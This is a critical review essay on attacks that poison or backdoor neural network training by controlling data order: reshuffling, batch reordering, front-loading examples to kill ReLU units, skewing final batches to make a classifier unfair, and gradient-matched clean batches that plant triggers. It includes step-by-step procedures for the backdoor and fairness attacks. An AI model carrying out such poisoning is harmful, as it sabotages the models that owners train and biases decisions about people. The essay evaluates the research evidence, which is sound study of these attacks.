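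Most of these results appear to come from single runs. The published table gives one accuracy per setting with no measure of variation between runs, and the error bars in the accompanying graphs show variation between batches within a run. Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence that one rule is more effective than another.

The CIFAR-10 target also had unusual optimiser settings, including Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default. Adam keeps one running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. The average of squares normally has the longer memory, but in the settings that Shumailov and colleagues list, its memory is about 10 batches and that of the gradient average is about 100.

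This could make sudden changes in the data more harmful. Suppose one parameter's gradient drops to a tenth of its former size and keeps its sign, as might happen when a low-to-high epoch ends on the hardest examples and the next one starts on the easiest. Forty batches later, the parameter's step is about 4.5 times its former size. With Adam's usual settings, it would have shrunk to about a ninth. The CIFAR-10 target may therefore have been unusually easy to disrupt, but Adam's settings can't explain the drops in accuracy on CIFAR-100 and AGNews, because those targets used SGD.

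Shumailov and colleagues also searched 432 combinations of settings for the reshuffling attack on ResNet-18. They varied which of the four rules was used and, for each network, the batch size, momentum and optimizer (SGD or Adam). They concluded that the attack works as long as the surrogate learns, has a high enough learning rate, and does not converge immediately. The last condition makes sense because a surrogate that already fits every example gives them all a loss near zero, which leaves little to sort by. But the plotted runs all used a learning rate of 0.1 and lasted fewer than 20 epochs, so the search does not show how well the attack works at a lower rate, or at one that decreases over a long run.

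### First-epoch scores

The reshuffling scores of 26% to 31% on CIFAR-10 are the accuracy of a ResNet-18 after one epoch of ordinary training. For each run, Shumailov and colleagues report the accuracy at the epoch with the lowest test loss. In the reshuffling runs this was the first epoch, when the attacker was still recording and the network was receiving unaltered batches.

The attacker had not yet applied any of the rules, so they cannot explain the differences between the four CIFAR-10 reshuffling rows. Once the sorting began, the image networks fell to about the level of guessing (10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100) and stayed there for almost all the remaining epochs. The table therefore understates the damage. It is more accurate to say that reshuffling stopped the image networks from learning than that it cut their accuracy to 30%.

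Some other numbers are hard to reconcile with this account. On CIFAR-10, the training accuracies beside the reshuffling scores are 17% to 23%, as expected from a first epoch. On CIFAR-100 they are 96% to 99.9%, which a ResNet-50 would not reach in one ordinary pass through a 100-class dataset, so they must come from a later epoch or a different kind of measurement.

The AGNews scores are also suspicious because they range from 56.5% to 89.2%, and four copies of a simple classifier should not differ by 33 points after an epoch of unsorted data. Some of the scores probably date from after the sorting began, even though the note under the table assigns all the reshuffling scores to the first epoch. If so, AGNews is the only task on which the table compares the reshuffling rules. Oscillation inward was the mildest there, as expected, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points, while the other rules lowered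 it by between 25 and 34.

### Stored batches and fresh ones

Replaying stored batches reuses the same random crops and rotations, so the network receives the same 50,000 altered pictures every time. It also keeps together the examples that happened to share a batch in the first epoch.

Shumailov and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the attack with an attacker who collects the data again every epoch. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, the accuracy lost to reordering fell from about 12 points to about 1 point or less, though reshuffling still did serious damage. They write that reordering improved accuracy in some settings.

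Their experiments on reordering CIFAR-10 fill three of the four cells in this comparison:

| | Honest order | Batches sorted by loss |
|---|---|---|
| New batches, crops and rotations every epoch | 90.5% | Lower by about 1 point or less |
| Batches, crops and rotations from the first epoch | No result | 78% to 80% |

The experiment lacks a run that replays the stored batches in a new random order every epoch, so it can't show that order alone caused the 12-point drop in accuracy. The top row does isolate the effect of order, but that effect is so small that it could occur by chance in a single run.

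Two other results suggest that most of the drop in accuracy comes from training on pictures whose crops and rotations never change. On CIFAR-10, reordering raised training accuracy from 95.5% to more than 99% while test accuracy fell. An order that stops a network from learning should lower both. The gap between them shows that the network memorised its training pictures, as one would expect if it saw the same crops and rotations every time.

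The AGNews result supports this too. AGNews is a text task, so there are no crops or rotations to freeze, and reordering hardly affected it even though the attacker also froze the batches there. But AGNews is also an easier task with a much simpler model, which may make it less sensitive in general, so this result can't replace the missing run.

Shumailov and colleagues describe memorisation as an aim of the attack. A real attacker who replayed stored copies would still do the damage, but the damage would come from stale data, and an attacker who controlled only the order could not cause it.

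The missing cell may not be close to 78%, however. Sorting and freezing may do more harm together than separately, because the same batches could keep arriving at the same bad moment. The effect of freezing also varies between experiments. It raised the training loss in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, but it helped enormously in LeDoux's arithmetic experiment. One of the two fixed orders that reached 99.5% there was a random order reused in every epoch, while fresh random orders of the same data reached only 0.30%.

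### Why reshuffling stops image networks from learning

Reshuffling does not depend on frozen batches, so its effect needs another explanation. The most obvious explanation is that batches of similar examples give biased gradients. The errors would cancel over an epoch if the parameters stayed fixed, but they can build up as the parameters change.

Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence*, measure how far they build up. They take the gradient of every batch at the start of the epoch, subtract the full gradient, and add up the differences in order of delivery. After *k* batches the total is

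$$\Phi_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta)\right)$$

The larger this total can get during an epoch, the weaker their guarantee of convergence. Their illustration uses essentially the same function as the one-parameter example above. With 200 examples, alternating between +1 and −1 keeps the size of the total to at most 1. In a random order it is typically about 7 halfway through the epoch, and in the sorted order it reaches 100.

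They then tried this on CIFAR-10 with batches that each held a single class. They kept the batches fixed and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, three times for each order. With a fresh random order every epoch, the network reached 73.5% accuracy. When an algorithm picked each next batch to keep the total as small as possible, it reached 88.4%. Both orders used the same batches, so the 15-point difference comes from the order. This is cleaner evidence than the reordering results of Shumailov and colleagues, although it compares a random order with a good one, not a hostile one.

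With ordinary mixed batches, choosing the order made no difference to accuracy, which was about 92.7% either way. Sorting fresh batches also had little effect in the attack experiments. Order seems to matter a lot only when each batch is unrepresentative of the data.

But 73.5% is far above guessing, so a network can learn a good deal from single-class batches in random order. Biased batches alone therefore don't explain why reshuffling stopped the network from learning. Theory doesn't explain this either. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses hostile reshuffling in problems where one set of parameters minimises a quantity while another maximises it, and presents its bounds as justifying the attack's effectiveness. Yet given enough epochs, its error bound under a hostile order still shrinks roughly as the inverse square of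 the number of epochs. That would explain slower training but not a network that never gets beyond guessing.

The hostile sequence may make the network forget. If many similar batches arrive in a row, the network adapts to them and loses what it learned from earlier ones. This is the same process as the build-up of biased gradients, described by its effect on what the network can still do. The AGNews results are consistent with this explanation. Under reshuffling, training accuracy on AGNews was 94% to 99%, higher than in honest training, while test accuracy fell below 66% under three of the four rules. A network would produce that pattern if it adapted to each run of similar articles but did poorly on a mixture.

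Sorting by loss could also make forgetting self-sustaining. If the surrogate degrades until it gives every picture the same scores, the loss on a picture depends only on its label, so sorting by loss sorts the pictures by class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, which would give the target about 156 batches of one class in a row. Those batches teach both networks to answer with that class whatever the picture, so the surrogate still gives every picture the same scores. Shumailov and colleagues don't report the classes in their sorted batches, so it is not clear whether this happened, though it would be easy to check.

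### The effect of batch normalisation

The image networks may also have failed because of batch normalisation, which standard versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 use throughout. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts from each internal signal its average over the current batch, then divides by its standard deviation. At test time there may be no batch to average over, so the layer uses running averages from training instead.

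Unrepresentative batches can interfere with batch normalization, which subtracts each signal's average over the batch. If a batch contains only cats, a signal that separates cats from other animals is high for every picture, so subtracting the average removes much of the information that the network needs to learn.

Sorting can also distort the running averages. PyTorch, a widely used training library, gives each new batch a weight of 0.1 in these averages by default, so the last 22 batches carry 90% of the weight, as in the one-parameter example. After an epoch sorted from low to high, the network would adjust every test picture using averages that come mostly from the hardest training pictures. Its accuracy could then be close to that of guessing, even if its other parameters had learned something useful.

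Mohtashami and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their ResNet-18 because they suspected it would have side effects with single-class batches. Their 73.5% result shows that a network without batch normalisation can tolerate such batches, but they did not test one with it. Their training differed from the attack in other ways too. For the single-class batches, they used SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, and the batches came in random order.

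Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The AGNews classifier, as Shumailov and colleagues describe it, doesn't use batch normalisation, but its accuracy still fell by 25 points or more under three of the rules. Their linear regression didn't use it either, and sorting the examples kept it from converging. It seems more likely that biased batches harm any model and that batch normalisation makes the harm much worse in image networks, perhaps enough to turn a large drop in accuracy into a complete failure.

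Two experiments would help to settle whether the attack damages batch normalisation's running averages more than what the network learns. One would repeat the reshuffling attack on a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. The other would take an attacked network, recompute its running averages on mixed batches while leaving everything else unchanged, and test it again. If accuracy recovered, the damage would have been mainly to the averages.

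### Smaller effects in curriculum studies

Studies of curricula have often found that order matters little. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared thousands of easy-first, difficult-first and random orderings while the training set grew over time. On standard benchmarks the curricula brought only marginal benefits, and random order did as well or better. Wu concluded that any benefit came from the growing training set.

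This is consistent with the reshuffling results, because curricula usually involve much less sorting. According to *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* (2021), earlier curriculum methods set a limit on difficulty and drew each batch at random from the examples within it. Once the limit covers the whole training set, training continues as usual. A reshuffling attacker instead sorts the entire set in every epoch. Curriculum researchers are also looking for orders that help, so their failure to find one is weak evidence of how harmful the worst order could be.

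Batch reordering is a closer match, and Shumailov and colleagues compare it to putting difficult examples first. On fresh batches, it made about as little difference as Wu's results would suggest. Li and colleagues changed only which examples came first, and they also describe their effect as modest.

Order can affect training even when every epoch contains the same examples. *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* tested two methods that use the same examples but arrange the batches in opposite orders. When the noisiest gradients came first, the test loss jumped after every epoch.

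Data order has also affected the performance of language models. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took three pretraining curricula, kept the data each model had used up to its best point, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled versions beat ordinary random training, so part of the gain came from the choice of data, but the ordered versions did better still.

*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) shows that comparing runs only by their best epochs can hide instability. The paper fine-tuned language models to write neural network designs. At three of five steps, the best score under random order matched or exceeded the best under the curriculum. But random order was less stable, and in one epoch none of the model's fifteen attempts produced a working design.

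The accuracies Shumailov and colleagues report are also from the best epoch of each run. They apply to a victim who saves the model after every epoch and keeps the best one. A victim who keeps the last one could get a much less accurate model, and in the reshuffling runs on images it would usually be no better than guessing.

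## Attacks confined to one stretch of training

If an attacker controls the order of the data for only part of a training run, later batches outside the attacker's control can undo the damage. The best evidence is for attacks at the end of training. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) shows that reordering only the last epoch can make a classifier more or less fair to women with little change in its overall accuracy. In experiments that attacked the start and the middle of training, accuracy was about 1 and 3 percentage points lower, respectively, but there were too few runs to rule out chance.

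### How fast honest training undoes an attack

In the one-parameter example, the most recent updates have the largest effect, so a few dozen normally ordered updates undo nearly all of an attacker's earlier influence. An attacker who can control only a limited number of updates therefore has the most effect by controlling the last ones.

In a model with many parameters, the displacement left by an attack shrinks faster in some directions than in others. If the loss is bowl-shaped and has curvature *h* in some direction, each update multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 − η*h*. With η = 0.1 and *h* = 1, the displacement halves in about 7 updates. With *h* = 0.0001, halving takes about 69,000 updates, or 44 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32. But low curvature limits the harm. A displacement of 1 adds 0.5 to the loss in the steep direction and only 0.00005 in the flat one.

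In a bowl-shaped loss, early damage either fades quickly or barely raises the training loss, though it might still affect predictions on unseen examples. Serious damage can last only if the loss surface has regions where training gets stuck.

### Switching off units at the start

Li and colleagues try to get a network stuck by using a weakness of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the result, *z*, if *z* is positive, and zero otherwise. When *z* is negative, a small change in the weights does not change the output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. A unit is dead when *z* is negative for every training example, because no example can then change its weights.

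Suppose a unit has one input that ranges from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.3 and a bias of −0.1. It is active whenever the input exceeds one third. If a few updates lower the weight to 0.05, *z* is at most −0.05 and the unit outputs zero for every input. A dead unit in the first layer will normally stay dead, because its inputs are the training images, which don't change. A dead unit in a deeper layer may revive if updates to earlier layers change its inputs.

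The attacker builds a list of examples to go first in training:

1. Start with an empty list, the victim's initial weights and a pool of 5,000 candidate images.
2. For each unused candidate, restore the initial weights, train on the list so far, and then train on the candidate.
3. Add up all the weights in one chosen layer.
4. Put the candidate that gives the lowest total at the end of the list.
5. Repeat until the list is long enough.

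The rule greedily picks the best next example without looking further ahead. It makes sense for deeper layers, where the inputs come from other ReLUs and are never negative, so lowering the weights lowers *z*. In the first layer, whether the rule makes sense depends on how the program scales the pixels. Many programs subtract the average brightness, which makes a digit's black background negative, so lowering the weights on those pixels raises *z*.

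The total is also a rough measure of how many units are dead, because it can fall while every unit stays active for some images. Li and colleagues report test accuracy but not the number of dead units, so their results do not show whether the attack works the way they intended.

The search is expensive as written. With *t* examples already on the list, there are 5,000 − *t* candidates to try, and each trial replays the list and adds one more example. For 100 places this comes to

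$$\sum_{t=0}^{99}(5000-t)(t+1) = 24{,}916{,}700$$

single-example updates. Five epochs of ordinary training on 60,000 images process 300,000 examples, so the search handles about 83 times as many examples as the training it attacks. Most of this is avoidable. An attacker who saves the network's state after each choice, instead of replaying the list, needs only 495,050 updates.

The attacker's knowledge limits this attack more than computing power does. The search starts from the victim's initial weights, so the attacker must have a copy of them or be able to reproduce them. Li and colleagues do not test whether a list made for one set of weights also harms a network that starts from different weights. The search also updates the weights after each example. If the victim trains in batches of 64, the 100 examples fill fewer than two of the 938 batches in an epoch, and their order within a batch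 has no effect.

### One point of accuracy on MNIST

Li and colleagues moved 20, 50, 75 or 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images to the front and trained a fully connected ReLU network for five epochs. With 100 images moved, final accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for clean training. The table shows how many percentage points each attacked network's accuracy was below the clean network's.

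| Epochs completed | Clean accuracy (%) | 20 moved | 50 moved | 75 moved | 100 moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.96 | −0.06 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 95.45 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 95.35 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 95.62 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 95.93 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

Each column comes from one run, and all runs used the same random seed. Longer lists mostly did more harm, but after five epochs, moving 20 images had lowered test accuracy by 0.54 points and moving 50 had lowered it by only 0.26. That difference amounts to 28 of the 10,000 test images.

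Nineteen of the twenty deficits are positive, but all are measured against the same clean run, which weakens the evidence. The deficits in all four columns peak after the second epoch, when the clean network reached 95.45% before getting slightly worse. An unusually good second epoch in the clean run would produce such a peak without any attack. Several clean runs with different seeds would show how much accuracy varies by chance, and a run that starts with 100 randomly chosen images would show whether the greedy choice matters.

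It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Li and colleagues place the chosen images before the rest of the training set, but they do not specify whether later epochs begin with the same images. If they do, the deficit after five epochs reflects five attacks, not one. Li and colleagues caution that the deficit does not show that the network could never recover. The deficit is also small. Their attacks that add 200 synthetic images, which are not order-only, usually produce a deficit of about 10 points even though the victim shuffled the data.

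### The credit-scoring example

A post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper announcing the 2021 attack makes a bolder claim about early order. In its hypothetical example, a company wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. The company collects data that represent the whole population fairly, but starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women and relies on "initialisation bias" to make the system sexist.

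The post reports no experiment for this case, and there are reasons to doubt that the attack would work. In the one-parameter example, 20 early updates would leave almost no trace after another 100. The effect could last longer in a neural network, but 20 examples are very few. In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuning experiments described earlier, poisoned examples also did very little when they were concentrated at the start.

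LeDoux suggests a reason early order might matter more than this. He proposes that each feature a network learns has a critical learning period, a window in which the feature is forming and order influences it most. These windows can fall at different times for different features. But his orderings ran through all of training, so his experiment can't show whether controlling one window would be enough.

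### One hostile epoch in the middle

Shumailov and colleagues tested a short attack later in training. They attacked an image classifier only in epoch 10 and used honest order in every other epoch. When the attack sorted whole batches from low loss to high, accuracy at epoch 100 was still about 3 points below normal. As a worst case for comparison, they filled each batch in the attacked epoch with examples of a single class, which requires only the labels and no surrogate model.

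Li and colleagues summarise the 2021 results by writing that one hostile epoch can in some cases undo previous progress. Losing that progress need not cause lasting damage. If the attack at epoch 10 returned the network to a state no better than a new one, the network would still have had 90 honest epochs by epoch 100, so it should perform about as well as an ordinary network at epoch 90. Accuracy usually changes little that late in a run, so lost time does not explain a deficit of 3 points. Either the attack left the network in a worse state than a random start, or the difference arose by chance.

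The 3-point deficit could plausibly be due to chance. Shumailov and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that their results come from individual runs, with a standard deviation of 1% to 3% on image tasks. If that describes the variation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 4.2 points, which puts the deficit between 0.7 and 2.1 standard deviations.

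It also fits poorly with their experiments on attacks that last for the whole run. When the attacker collected fresh batches and sorted them by loss in every epoch after the first, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about 1 point or less. It would be strange if one sorted epoch followed by 90 unattacked ones did more harm than 99 sorted epochs. However, the two figures are not quite comparable, because the full-run accuracies come from the best epoch and the 3-point deficit is measured at epoch 100. A network whose accuracy still fluctuates could be 3 points below normal at epoch 100 and close to normal a few epochs earlier.

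Even if the attacker replayed stored crops and rotations, the network would have little opportunity to memorise them in one epoch, so replayed images are a less likely cause of the deficit here than in the full-run attacks. If the deficit persisted over repeated runs, it would be better evidence that data order causes harm than the 12-point drop in the full-run table.

### Measuring fairness between groups

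Overall accuracy can stay the same even when a classifier starts making many more errors on one group and many fewer on another. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 men and 100 on 1,000 women. If it later makes 60 errors on the men and 140 on the women, its overall accuracy is still 90%.

Ganesh and colleagues studied changes of this kind. Their main task was to predict whether a person in California earned more than $50,000, using ten facts from 2018 census data, such as age, occupation and sex. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 ReLUs, for 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.

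They measured fairness with average odds, which combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of high earners whom the network correctly labels as high earners. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly labels as high earners. Average odds is the mean gap between women and men on these rates:

$$\text{AO} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}-\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}| + |\text{FPR}_{\text{women}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{men}}|\,\right)$$

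If the network correctly identifies 80% of high-earning men and 70% of high-earning women, and wrongly labels 15% of the other men and 11% of the other women as high earners, average odds is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points. Zero means the rates are equal for men and women, and a higher number means a less fair network.

Average odds varied widely between runs even though overall performance was fairly stable. To find the cause, Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with different initial weights but the same shuffles, and 50 with the same initial weights but different shuffles. They recorded average odds after every epoch from 100 to 300 and calculated the correlation between each pair of runs. The average correlation was 0.94 when runs shared the same shuffles and 0.04 when they shared the same initial weights.

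Networks that received the data in the same order became more and less fair in the same epochs, regardless of where they had started. The pattern also appeared on an employment task (correlations of 0.89 and 0.01) and on a task of recognising smiles in celebrity photographs (0.92 and 0.01). It weakened when the networks used dropout, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.13 at a dropout rate of 30%.

Ganesh and colleagues trace the instability to small groups. High-earning women were the rarest of the four combinations of sex and income in the data, and the share whose predicted label changed at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice that of any other combination. The network's predictions for them are less certain, so a small change to the network moves more of them across the threshold.

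### Choosing the last batches

Ganesh and colleagues then measured how quickly order takes effect by training 1,000 saved networks from different runs and epochs on the same short sequence of batches. The more batches the networks had in common, the closer their fairness scores became. The scores converged on a fair value if the sequence came from the end of an epoch that had produced a fair network, and on an unfair value if the epoch had produced an unfair one. Batches drawn at random from the same epochs also brought the scores together, but at an unpredictable value. This matches the one-parameter example.

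An attacker can use this by choosing what the last batches contain. Ganesh and colleagues fixed a ratio, such as one high-earning woman for every low-earning woman, and built as many batches with that ratio as the data allowed. They put these batches at the end of the epoch and the leftover examples, shuffled, at the start. Every example still appeared exactly once, so this is an order-only attack.

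Suppose the data contain 300 high-earning and 700 low-earning women. At a ratio of 1:1, the final batches use all 300 high earners and 300 of the low earners, and the other 400 low earners go to the start. At 1:3, they use 233 high earners and 699 low earners, leaving only 67 high earners and one low earner for the start. The final stretch can therefore fill most of the epoch if the ratio is slightly skewed, but it is shorter if the ratio is extreme because one kind of example runs out sooner.

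Ganesh and colleagues took networks that had already converged and trained them for one more epoch in such an order. They call the 1:1 order EqualOrder and the 1:3 order AdvOrder. EqualOrder made the networks about as fair as common bias-mitigation methods do, and AdvOrder made them clearly less fair than ordinary training does. Overall accuracy changed little at moderate ratios but fell noticeably at extreme ones.

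They repeated the test on networks trained with two bias-mitigation methods:

- Reweighing gives more weight to examples from rare combinations of group and label. It was not enough to counter AdvOrder. EqualOrder also made these networks less fair, this time to the majority, because the weights and the order both favoured the minority.
- Equalized odds loss adds a penalty for unfair predictions to the training objective. It limited the damage from AdvOrder because the penalty responds as the network changes, but the network still became less fair.

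The attacker needs to know each person's group and label, both of which are recorded in the income data, but does not need losses, gradients or a surrogate model. This makes the attack much simpler than sorting by loss. It also produces the outcome described in the credit-scoring example, a sexist model trained on representative data. A company that wanted such a model would do better to put the skewed examples last.

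### Fairness in larger models

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, have since found similar instability in a much larger model, used for speech recognition. The model, Granite-Speech-2B, combines a speech encoder with a language model of about two billion parameters. They adapted it by training on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, with different random seeds and at several levels of audio compression, and compared its word error rates across groups of speakers.

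Their main measure was the gap in error rate between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced set of nine runs, with three seeds and three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. But compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gap between genders and 90.8% of that between age groups.

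Every run started from identical weights, so the seed could affect a run only through data order and dropout. When Ginjala and colleagues switched dropout off, 78% of the spread between seeds on the main measure remained. They do not attribute all of the remaining spread to data order, because they did not control small differences in how the graphics processors add numbers.

Ordinary validation did not reveal how much the seed mattered. Across six seeds, error rates on clean audiobook speech differed by at most 0.04 points, while those on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, differed by up to 8.57. The seed mattered more than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training data, but in only 6 of 30 with 960 hours. Training for more epochs did not average out the differences between seeds, even though the data was reshuffled. The spread on the main measure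 was 1.2 times as large after three epochs as after one.

These orders were random, and each covered the whole run. They show how much the gap can vary by chance, but not how far an attacker could push it or whether reordering only the final batches would be enough.

Some measures of bias vary much less across random seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned Llama models and measured shifts in their internal representations of social groups. The standard deviation across three seeds was 0.003. Ganesh and colleagues looked only at final decisions, where a small change in a score can turn a yes into a no. Data order may plausibly change many borderline decisions while leaving the internal representations much the same, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

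### Whether early damage can outlast later training

The epoch-10 experiment suggests that one bad epoch can affect a network for 90 epochs, whereas the fairness experiments suggest that one epoch is enough to replace the effect of all earlier training. Both could be true, because Shumailov and colleagues measured overall accuracy, while Ganesh and colleagues measured how errors were divided between groups. A network could remain 3 points less accurate than it would have been without the attack, while the gap in errors between men and women depended on the most recent batches.

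The networks were also in different conditions, because Ganesh and colleagues took theirs from honest runs that had already converged. One explanation they offer for the rapid changes in fairness is that separately trained networks end up in low-loss regions with no barrier between them. A hostile epoch early in training might push a network out of these regions, and dead ReLUs, for example, could keep it from returning. The fairness experiments do not rule this out, because none of their networks had been through such an epoch.

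Still, the evidence for fast forgetting is much stronger. It comes from many runs on three tasks, while the lasting loss of accuracy appeared in only a few runs and could be due to chance. A fair comparison would apply the same hostile epoch to the same network at the start, middle and end of training, with several seeds each time. It would then record overall accuracy and the gap between groups in every later epoch.

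In attacks on fairness, fast forgetting helps the attacker only if no honest training follows. Ganesh and colleagues did not run an honest epoch after AdvOrder. In a separate test, however, a single epoch in a shared random order brought networks with very different histories to nearly the same fairness score. An honest epoch after the attack would therefore probably remove most of its effect. An attacker who doesn't know when training will stop would have to skew the end of every epoch.

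The learning rate also affects which batches most influence the final result. If the rate in the one-parameter example falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 1,000 updates, the last 22 updates carry only about 2% of the weight, compared with 90% at a constant rate, and the most influential update comes about 100 steps before the end. An attacker would then have to place the skewed batches earlier, when the learning rate is still high enough.

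## Implanting chosen errors and triggers with clean examples

An attacker who skews the last batches can move errors from men to women, but can't choose the label of a particular picture. Shumailov and colleagues tried two ways to gain this finer control. In batch-order poisoning, the attacker steers the network into giving one chosen input a chosen wrong label. In batch-order backdooring, the attacker tries to make the network give a chosen label to any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In both attacks, the network trains only on genuine, correctly labeled examples, so a scan of the training set for doctored images would find none.

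Despite their names, both attacks are forms of batch replacement, because the attacker adds extra batches of genuine examples to ordinary training.

### Matching a malicious update

An update depends only on the average gradient of the batch, and very different batches can have nearly the same average. An attacker who can't insert a malicious example can therefore use gradient matching, which means looking for genuine examples whose combined update resembles the one the malicious example would cause.

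In the one-parameter model, the genuine examples have targets of +1 or −1, and θ starts at 0. Suppose the attacker wants to train on four fake examples with a target of +0.5. Their average gradient is −0.5. A genuine batch of three +1 examples and one −1 example also has an average target of 0.5, so it gives the same gradient and the same update. About a quarter of random batches of four have this composition.

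Batches of genuine examples can't match the gradient of a fake target of +5, because a batch gradient is an average of genuine gradients and can't lie outside their range. The fake target's gradient at θ = 0 is −5, while the closest genuine batch, four +1 examples, has a gradient of −1. Repeating that batch pushes θ towards +1 but never past it.

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker works as follows:

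1. Copy some training images, add the trigger to the copies and label them with the target class. These malicious examples never reach the victim.
2. Compute the gradient that they would produce in the victim's network, or in the surrogate if the attack is black-box.
3. Draw 300 random batches of unaltered examples and compute the gradient of each.
4. Send the victim the batch whose gradient is closest to the malicious one.
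5. Repeat the procedure with the updated network.

Closeness here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all parameters. For poisoning, the malicious example is the one chosen input with its wrong label, and the rest is the same.

Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack worked best when they filled part of each batch, up to 30%, with ordinary examples. Choosing more of the batch improved the match but interfered more with normal learning. They also found that random sampling worked well enough, although a more sophisticated search might find better batches.

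The search takes considerable computation. Each hostile batch requires 300 gradients, so 80 batches require 24,000, about as many as 15 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32.

### One chosen image

For the poisoning test, Shumailov and colleagues trained four image networks on clean data for 10 epochs and then fed each of them 95 chosen batches. The aim was to push one randomly selected image into a target class. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 gave the image the target label after three to five batches, MobileNet after about 10, and VGG-16 after about 50. (VGG-11 and VGG-16 are older image networks with 11 and 16 layers.)

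The attack succeeded in all four attempts, each with a single image and a single target class. This shows that it can work, but four attempts are too few to tell how often it would. The networks lost up to 10% of their accuracy, so about a thousand other images in CIFAR-10's 10,000-image test set could have been classified differently too. Shumailov and colleagues don't report how many other images moved into the target class, so it is hard to tell how precisely the attack targeted its one image.

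### A trigger on any image

The backdoor experiments used two triggers, a flag-like pattern that spans the image and a set of nine white lines that covers the top part. Each alters 30% of the image, so both are far more conspicuous than the single red pixel that Shumailov and colleagues use to illustrate an ordinary backdoor.

The victim was a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, and the black-box attacker used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of test images containing the trigger that the victim assigned the target label. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across target classes.

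| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Images with the trigger added | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Flag, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| White lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| White lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

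The flag trigger clearly had an effect, even in the black-box attack, where the attacker couldn't see the victim's network. The white lines had a modest effect in the white-box attack and a slight one in the black-box attack.

Shumailov and colleagues write that their backdoors can perform on a par with backdoors made from altered data. Only the white-box attack with the flag trigger at batch size 32 comes close, and its success depended heavily on the target class, whereas success with altered data hardly varied by class. The attack averaged 91% with a standard deviation of 13 points, and because no class can exceed 100%, at least one class must have been at roughly 80% or lower.

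The paper's introduction gives the 91% white-box result alongside the 68% black-box result, but the two come from different batch sizes. Losing access to the victim's network lowered the attacker's result by 35 points at a batch size of 32, but by only one point at 128. The black-box results for the flag show no obvious pattern across batch sizes, and the spreads are wide enough that there may be none.

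Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. In the white-box attack with the flag trigger at batch size 32, it was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% after ordinary training and 73.3% after training on altered images. This helps the attacker, because a victim who measured only clean test accuracy would see nothing wrong.

The trigger also caused many errors that the attacker hadn't asked for. In the black-box flag attack at batch size 64, 78% of triggered images got a wrong label, while 49% got the target label. At least 29% of them therefore went to some other wrong class. (The text of the paper defines this error rate as excluding the target class, but the caption counts all wrong labels. The caption must be right, because the rate is about 90% for altered data, where nearly every image gets the target label and a tenth of them belong there.)

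### Fifty commas

Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiment on AGNews with a trigger of 50 commas. At batch size 32, the share of triggered articles that got the target label rose from 16% after ordinary training to 69 ± 24% in the white-box attack and 58 ± 20% in the black-box one. Accuracy on articles without the trigger fell from 83.8% to around 79%.

The attack was again less effective with larger batches. Raising the batch size from 64 to 128 reduced the white-box figure from 36% to 5% and the black-box figure from 32% to 3%.

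The baselines in this experiment are oddly low, at 16%, 11% and 0.2%. AGNews has four classes, so the share of inputs that get the target label should average about 25% over the four possible targets. Perhaps the experiment covered only some of them. The increase at batch size 32 is still large, but its size could change with a different selection of targets.

### How many hostile batches, and how long the trigger lasts

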